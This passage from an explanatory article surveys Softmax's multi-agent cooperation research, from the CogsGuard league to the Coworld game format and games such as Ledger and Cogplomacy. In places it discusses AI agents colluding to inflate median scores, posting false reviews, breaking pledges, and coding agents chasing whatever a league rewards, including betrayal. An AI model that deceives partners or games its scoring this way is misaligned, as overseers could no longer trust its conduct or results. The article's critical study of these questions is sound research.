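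In Bloomin's kinship scores, all teammates have a kinship of 1, so agent A in the earlier example would always do best to give its resource to agent B. A might not know that B needs it or how to reach B in time, but A has no reason to refuse. An agent that would abandon its partners as soon as their interests diverged could therefore get an excellent VORP. Baker's experiments at OpenAI were more informative on this point because Baker removed the shared reward before testing whether agents still cooperated.

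Coordination is still a problem for agents that share a goal. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) reports experiments in which agents choose their own goals, and it measures goal alignment separately from reward. Aligning the goals during training improved later performance. But two agents that had picked the same cooperative goal, which required them to reach different landmarks, still had to work out who would go where. ALB tested this kind of coordination and, by design, left out goal alignment.

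To see whether agents specialised, the researchers in the same experiments calculated how often each agent went to its preferred landmark when it had a given cooperative goal. An agent that went there in 7 of 10 episodes scored 0.7. A similar measure would have suited CogsGuard. Counting how often each Cog took its usual role would help substantiate the claim that Softmax's agents tend to discover stable roles. It could also show whether they change roles when a new partner needs them to.

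Softmax planned to address the objection about shared goals. In the long run, it wrote, ALB would include human participants and require agents to develop shared goals instead of aligning around fixed ones, to coordinate between several groups, and eventually to align around shared values. Softmax thereby conceded that the first game measured something narrower than organic alignment. The plan addresses the right gap, since a game in which agents start with partly conflicting interests would be a much better test.

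Softmax does not seem to have got that far with ALB. As of version 0.24.3, Cogs vs Clips was still the league's only game. That version could run games with several teams, each with its own policy, which may have been a step towards coordination between groups. A person could also control a Cog when playing locally, so people could already try out agents as partners, but nothing in the READMEs suggests that the league scored them.

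### Few records of the league survive

Of the seasons named in the READMEs, "beta-cogsguard", "beta-cvc-no-clips" and "beta-teams-small" were probably real, because the instructions for new entrants used each of them at some point. "Beta-cvc" and "alb-season-1" appear only in sample commands. Judging by its name, the "no-clips" season left out the automated opponents. If so, Scramblers would have had no enemy territory to clear, and the game would have required less cooperation between roles than CogsGuard was designed to require.

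Softmax let anyone read the leaderboards and match histories without logging in, but searches found no standings from before May 2026, no count of entrants and no scores. One README uses "slanky:v88" as an example of a policy name. The number suggests that someone had uploaded many versions of the policy, but searches found no record of how it performed. Softmax had retired CoGames and some of the infrastructure behind it by 30 May 2026, according to *cogames* (2026), but may have kept the results elsewhere.

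It is also unknown whether trained or scripted policies did better. This matters because Metta was built to find out whether cooperation arises through learning. If a hand-written script topped the table, its cooperation came from the programmer rather than from learning. The league would still have been a useful contest between programmers, and perhaps a source of good partners to train against, but it would have provided no evidence about how agents learn to align.

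By version 0.24.3, policies could also call language models, and entrants could attach the access keys needed. But the local evaluation commands gave an agent 250 milliseconds per action by default, and an agent that took longer did nothing for that step. A language model would often be too slow to choose every move. Metta AI's *Policies*, a repository that the organisation archived on 13 May 2026, contains a framework that avoids this problem by having ordinary code pick each action while a language model gives strategic advice in the background. Between games, a language model reviews what went wrong and edits the code. The README gives the example of an agent that improves from 3 out of 10 to 8 out of 10 over five games, but it doesn't name the game, and the figures look more like an illustration than a measured result. This kind of agent doesn't fit neatly into either category, because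 it improves with experience but ends up as a script.

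## Since May 2026: many games, played by language models and coding agents

On 30 May 2026 Softmax replaced CoGames with an almost empty package, version 0.28.0. Anyone who installs it gets only a notice that Softmax has retired CoGames in favour of Coworld, a format for multiplayer games of any kind.

Softmax kept the parts of CoGames that help designers build games, moving the core code, the code for game variants and the developer kit for CogsGuard into MettaGrid. It dropped the commands for playing and training, the policy code and the built-in settings for Cogs vs Clips, which depended on infrastructure that no longer existed. It presumably also dropped the command that calculated VORP.

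Cogs vs Clips is now a Coworld and still runs on CogsGuard and MettaGrid. It used to be the league's only game, but Softmax's Observatory, a catalogue of Coworlds, now has 44 entries, including versions of Catan, Codenames, StarCraft and Magic: The Gathering, and a recent version of Neural MMO.

The code is now spread over several repositories. Softmax adapted part of its Coworld documentation from a file in the main Metta repository and links to a separate repository for Coworld. Metta AI archived an older, standalone MettaGrid repository on 3 April 2026, but the engine is still available as a package. The newest MettaGrid version found in searches is 0.26.15, which presumably came out after 28 April 2026, when *mettagrid* listed 0.26.13 as the current version. Coworld has a more recent dated release, version 0.1.69 of 2 November 2026.

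### How a Coworld runs

A Coworld keeps the game and the players in separate containers. A container holds a program with everything it needs to run, so the program works the same way on different computers. The game container applies the rules and keeps the score. A manifest file lists the programs, the settings, the number of seats and the format of the messages between the game and the players.

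According to Softmax, an episode goes like this:

1. The runner, a program that manages the episode, creates an access token for each seat and starts the game container.
2. Once the game is ready, the runner starts one player container per seat.
3. Each player connects to the game and exchanges messages with it in the game's own format.
4. When the game ends, the players exit and the runner collects the results, the logs and a replay.

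A player can be a script, a trained network or a program that calls a language model, and designers no longer have to fit their games onto MettaGrid's square cells. But every game has its own message format, so an author usually has to write a new player for each one. A high rating shows skill at one game and may be a poor predictor of how well the same agent would cooperate in another.

Authors must certify a game before publishing it. Metta AI's *Coworld Guide*, which describes an early version, says certification checks the manifest and the containers, runs one short episode, and tests the replay and the results file. Softmax also tells authors to read the results and watch a replay, because a container can start properly and still produce nonsense. These steps do not test whether the game measures anything useful about cooperation.

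The early version also required five supporting programs, including a "grader" to score how interesting an episode was to the game's creator and a "diagnoser" to advise a player's author. Only the game and player parts fully worked then. Softmax has since made the supporting programs optional, and its own system now schedules the league matches.

To compete, an author uploads a fixed version of a policy and submits it to a league, which places it in a division. Softmax then runs rounds of matches that update the standings. Authors can also request test episodes against chosen opponents without entering the league. Softmax's *Coworld* includes a command that works out how many episodes are needed to compare an old policy with a new one, an improvement on the old "pickup" command, which ran one episode by default. People can also join games alongside AI agents, as Softmax had planned for ALB.

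### Improving a player with a coding agent

In *Train, eval, test, repeat*, Softmax invites people to work with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software. Together they write a player, enter it in a league, study its matches and change it. The framework in Metta AI's *Policies* repository already worked similarly.

In Ledger, for example, a coding agent might see in the replays that its player keeps trusting partners with a record of cheating. It could add an instruction to check each partner's record, run the old and new versions against the same opponents, and submit the new version if it did better.

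Most of the learning now happens between episodes, when a person or a coding agent reads the evidence and rewrites a prompt or a program, although authors can still train their own networks. At the time of the *Coworld Guide*, Softmax paid for language-model use through Bedrock, Amazon's model service, and authors who used other providers had to pay for it themselves.

Softmax says that the cooperation and negotiation skills agents pick up this way "carry into the real world", but offers no evidence. A coding agent trying to climb a league's rankings will look for whatever the game rewards, which will be reliable teamwork in some games and well-timed betrayal in others.

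### Ledger: a dilemma with a public record

Softmax's *Ledger* comes closest to Metta's original question. Eight players meet in pairs and choose whether to treat each other fairly. Each player keeps the same alias for the whole episode, and all its moves go on a public record. Over 14 rounds, each player meets every other player twice, but never in consecutive rounds.

Each meeting is one of three games:

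- a prisoner's dilemma (50% of meetings);
- a trust game (30%), in which one player invests coins with another, who chooses what percentage to return;
- an ultimatum game (20%), in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it.

Both players commit at the same time. In the trust game, the second player chooses the percentage before seeing the investment. In the ultimatum game, the second player sets the lowest offer it will accept. In all three games, a player gets 6 coins for fair play, 10 to 12 for exploiting a partner, and 0 for being exploited. Softmax's summary doesn't give the payoff for mutual betrayal, but in a prisoner's dilemma it has to be between 0 and 6.

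Since a pair meets only twice, a player that gets cheated has at most one chance to retaliate. The public record lets everyone else punish the cheater too. Players can also post one-line reviews of their last partner on a board that everyone reads. The reviews don't change any payoffs, so a player could post a false one to damage a rival.

A player's score is the median of its 14 payoffs, which is the average of the seventh and eighth when they are in order. Softmax chose it to stop friends from inflating each other's scores. It also changes the dilemma a good deal, as these invented results show, with successful exploitation paying 12:

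| Results of 14 meetings | Mean payoff | Median (the score) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 fair | 6 | 6 |
| 8 fair, 6 in which the player exploits its partner | 8.6 | 6 |
| 6 fair, 8 in which the player exploits its partner | 9.4 | 12 |
| 8 fair, 6 in which its partner exploits the player | 3.4 | 6 |
| 6 fair, 8 in which its partner exploits the player | 2.6 | 0 |

If a player's other meetings are all fair, it gains nothing by cheating up to six times and loses nothing by being cheated up to six times. A completely trusting player could therefore share a table with three players who always cheat and still score 6, because it meets each of them only twice. A fourth such player would reduce its score to 0.

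This makes cooperation easier to keep up than in an ordinary repeated dilemma, where nobody can punish a betrayal in the last round. In Ledger, a player with thirteen fair results can't raise its score by cheating in the fourteenth. But its fairness is also less impressive, because it gives up nothing by being fair.

Colluding players can sometimes raise a median score, although Softmax calls the median the one statistic that a cartel can't pump. For example, a player that has exploited strangers six times and been fair otherwise has a score of 6. If an accomplice lets it win both of their meetings, it has eight high payoffs and its score rises to at least 10. Softmax flags pairs of players that get unusually high payoffs from each other, but it doesn't change their scores.

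It is hard to tell from the standings how fairly the entrants played. In round 359, all seven tied for first place with a score of 6, and each had a rating of 1000. This would happen if every player were fair, but also if every player cheated several times in an episode, as long as none cheated or was cheated often enough to change its median.

A tie at 6 could also come from Ledger's two scripted players, which take over every seat when no language model is available. One, "mirror", returns the treatment it gets but can forgive, and the other, "shark", is greedy. A table full of mirrors would presumably tie at 6. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right, but the replays should, since they record each move.

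Whatever the cause, the tie is bad for the improvement loop, because authors can't use the league to learn which prompt is better if every prompt scores 6. Bloomin had hoped that agents would keep setting each other new problems, but Ledger's agents apparently weren't doing so at this point.

### Negotiation in Cogplomacy and a puzzle for one

Softmax's *Cogplomacy* is a version of the board game Diplomacy, in which seven powers fight over Europe. Before each movement phase, each language model writes one public message and up to six private letters, then all the models submit their orders at the same time. Their promises are not binding. A power wins outright by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. If no power does so by the time limit, each power's score depends on its share of the centres at that point.

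Players know each other only by country, so they can't recognise an old ally from another episode. They can attach formal pledges to their messages, such as a promise to stay out of a province, and the game records every broken pledge as a "stab". This makes honesty much easier to measure than in Ledger. Researchers could count how often each policy keeps its word, and whether it still does when breaking it would win a supply centre. The standings show only ratings. These ranged from 850 to 1158 around round 475, so Cogplomacy, unlike Ledger, does separate its entrants.

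In Softmax's *Sokoban*, one player works alone, pushing four crates onto marked squares in a walled room. The player can't pull crates, so a crate in the wrong corner is stuck and the level ends. Each episode has six levels, with at most 200 moves per level.

The policies named Beta and Alpha ranked first and second in Cogplomacy but last and second-last in Sokoban. The same name can refer to different programs in different games, so these rankings may not show that negotiation and planning are different skills. If the same model played both games with equally general instructions, its Sokoban results could help separate social ability from general problem-solving.

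Other Coworlds address the main weakness of Cogs vs Clips, which is that teammates shared the same goal from the start. In Zero Sum, 16 agents fight in teams of two until one team is left, and its two members then fight each other in the finale. Partners must therefore cooperate even though they know their interests may diverge. This resembles Baker's test, in which the shared reward disappeared, except that here the players know about the change in advance. Cogherence, a game about mining and auctions, lets rivals talk in public and in private but doesn't hold them to anything they say.

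### Red Button, Blue Button

A month before retiring CoGames, Softmax published an argument for training language models in social games. Agarwal starts from a poll that spread on Twitter. In the poll's scenario, everyone in the world privately presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red survive.

People asked Claude, ChatGPT and Grok the question. Agarwal was more interested in how answers within a model family changed with the amount of reasoning. Models that answered quickly often leaned towards blue. They chose red more often when they reasoned for longer or had more training in formal problem-solving. Agarwal doesn't give the size of this effect in the essay's prose.

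The usual argument for red is that it guarantees survival. If blue wins, one person's vote makes no difference, and if blue loses, pressing red saves that person's life. Agarwal considers this reasoning valid but "disastrously incomplete", because the best choice depends on what other people are likely to do. If everyone can count on a blue majority, blue saves even the people who make mistakes, while red saves everyone only if every person presses it.

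Agarwal mentions in a footnote that one vote could break a tie, but thinks red would still be better under most assumptions. That conclusion seems doubtful for someone who values every life equally. Suppose there are N voters and the blue share is equally likely to be anything from 40% to 60%. The chance that one vote decides the result is about 1/(0.2N), and a deciding blue vote saves about N/2 people. Pressing blue therefore saves 2.5 other lives on average, while the voter has a 50% chance of dying. If the blue share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, pressing blue saves half a life on average, which equals the voter's expected loss. Red is clearly better for such a person only if a blue majority looks unlikely.

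Agarwal attributes the models' behaviour to their training. In this account, human text and ratings give them habits such as protecting the vulnerable, and training on maths and code then teaches them to ignore the framing and optimise. As a remedy, Agarwal proposes "Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution", in which models learn in environments where reputation, bargaining and broken trust have real consequences. Agarwal compares this to programming, where models learned a lot from reading code but became much more reliable once they could train on whether their code worked.

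The essay says its results are inconclusive, since models can take on different personas and small changes in wording can change their answers. The explanation is also untested. Longer reasoning could lead to red because the argument for red takes a few steps to work out, whatever the model's training. A model's answer to a hypothetical poll may not reliably predict how it treats partners it has to meet again.

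### What language models change about the question

Metta's early experiments were meant to explain where cooperation comes from. An agent that starts with a random network has no concept of fairness, so if it learns to share, the cause must be the rewards, the environment and the learning algorithm. A language model's training data includes many descriptions of fairness, and very likely discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, so if the model cooperates in Ledger, it may be following advice that people wrote decades ago.

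Ledger also makes all its language-model calls to one model family, Anthropic's Claude, so entrants differ mainly in their prompts. Players that reason alike may trust each other easily, somewhat like the genetically identical agents in Rosseau and colleagues' experiments. An alliance among such similar players is weak evidence of how an agent would treat a person, or even another company's model. Softmax could test the effect of this similarity by mixing model families in the same game. It could also disguise the dilemmas as unfamiliar tasks to see how much the models depend on recognising a famous game.

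In return, the results are about the type of AI people use. A finding about small networks in a gridworld has to carry over to very different systems before it matters for alignment. Researchers can directly study whether the cooperative habits that language models learned from people persist when cheating is advantageous. That question is narrower than how cooperation arises, but probably more urgent.

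As a related reason for its current approach, Softmax says that alignment in the real world is social and always changing, whereas today's AIs train on fixed problems that they solve alone. This supports using multiplayer games, but it would apply equally to agents trained from scratch. The only reason given in the retirement notice for CoGames is the missing infrastructure. Softmax still describes its research as the study of how agents learn to share goals and take on specialised roles, so it presents Coworld as a continuation of the same project.

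In October 2026 Bloomin and Shear returned to the theory in two essays. Softmax introduces *Origins of Trust* by claiming that every alignment plan ends with AI systems that people trust, and that there are two theories of where this trust comes from. These are presumably control from above and organic alignment, which the company contrasted in 2025. *The Field of AI Alignment* surveys the main approaches, including their assumptions, funders and weakest points. Softmax mentions no experiments in its summaries of the essays.
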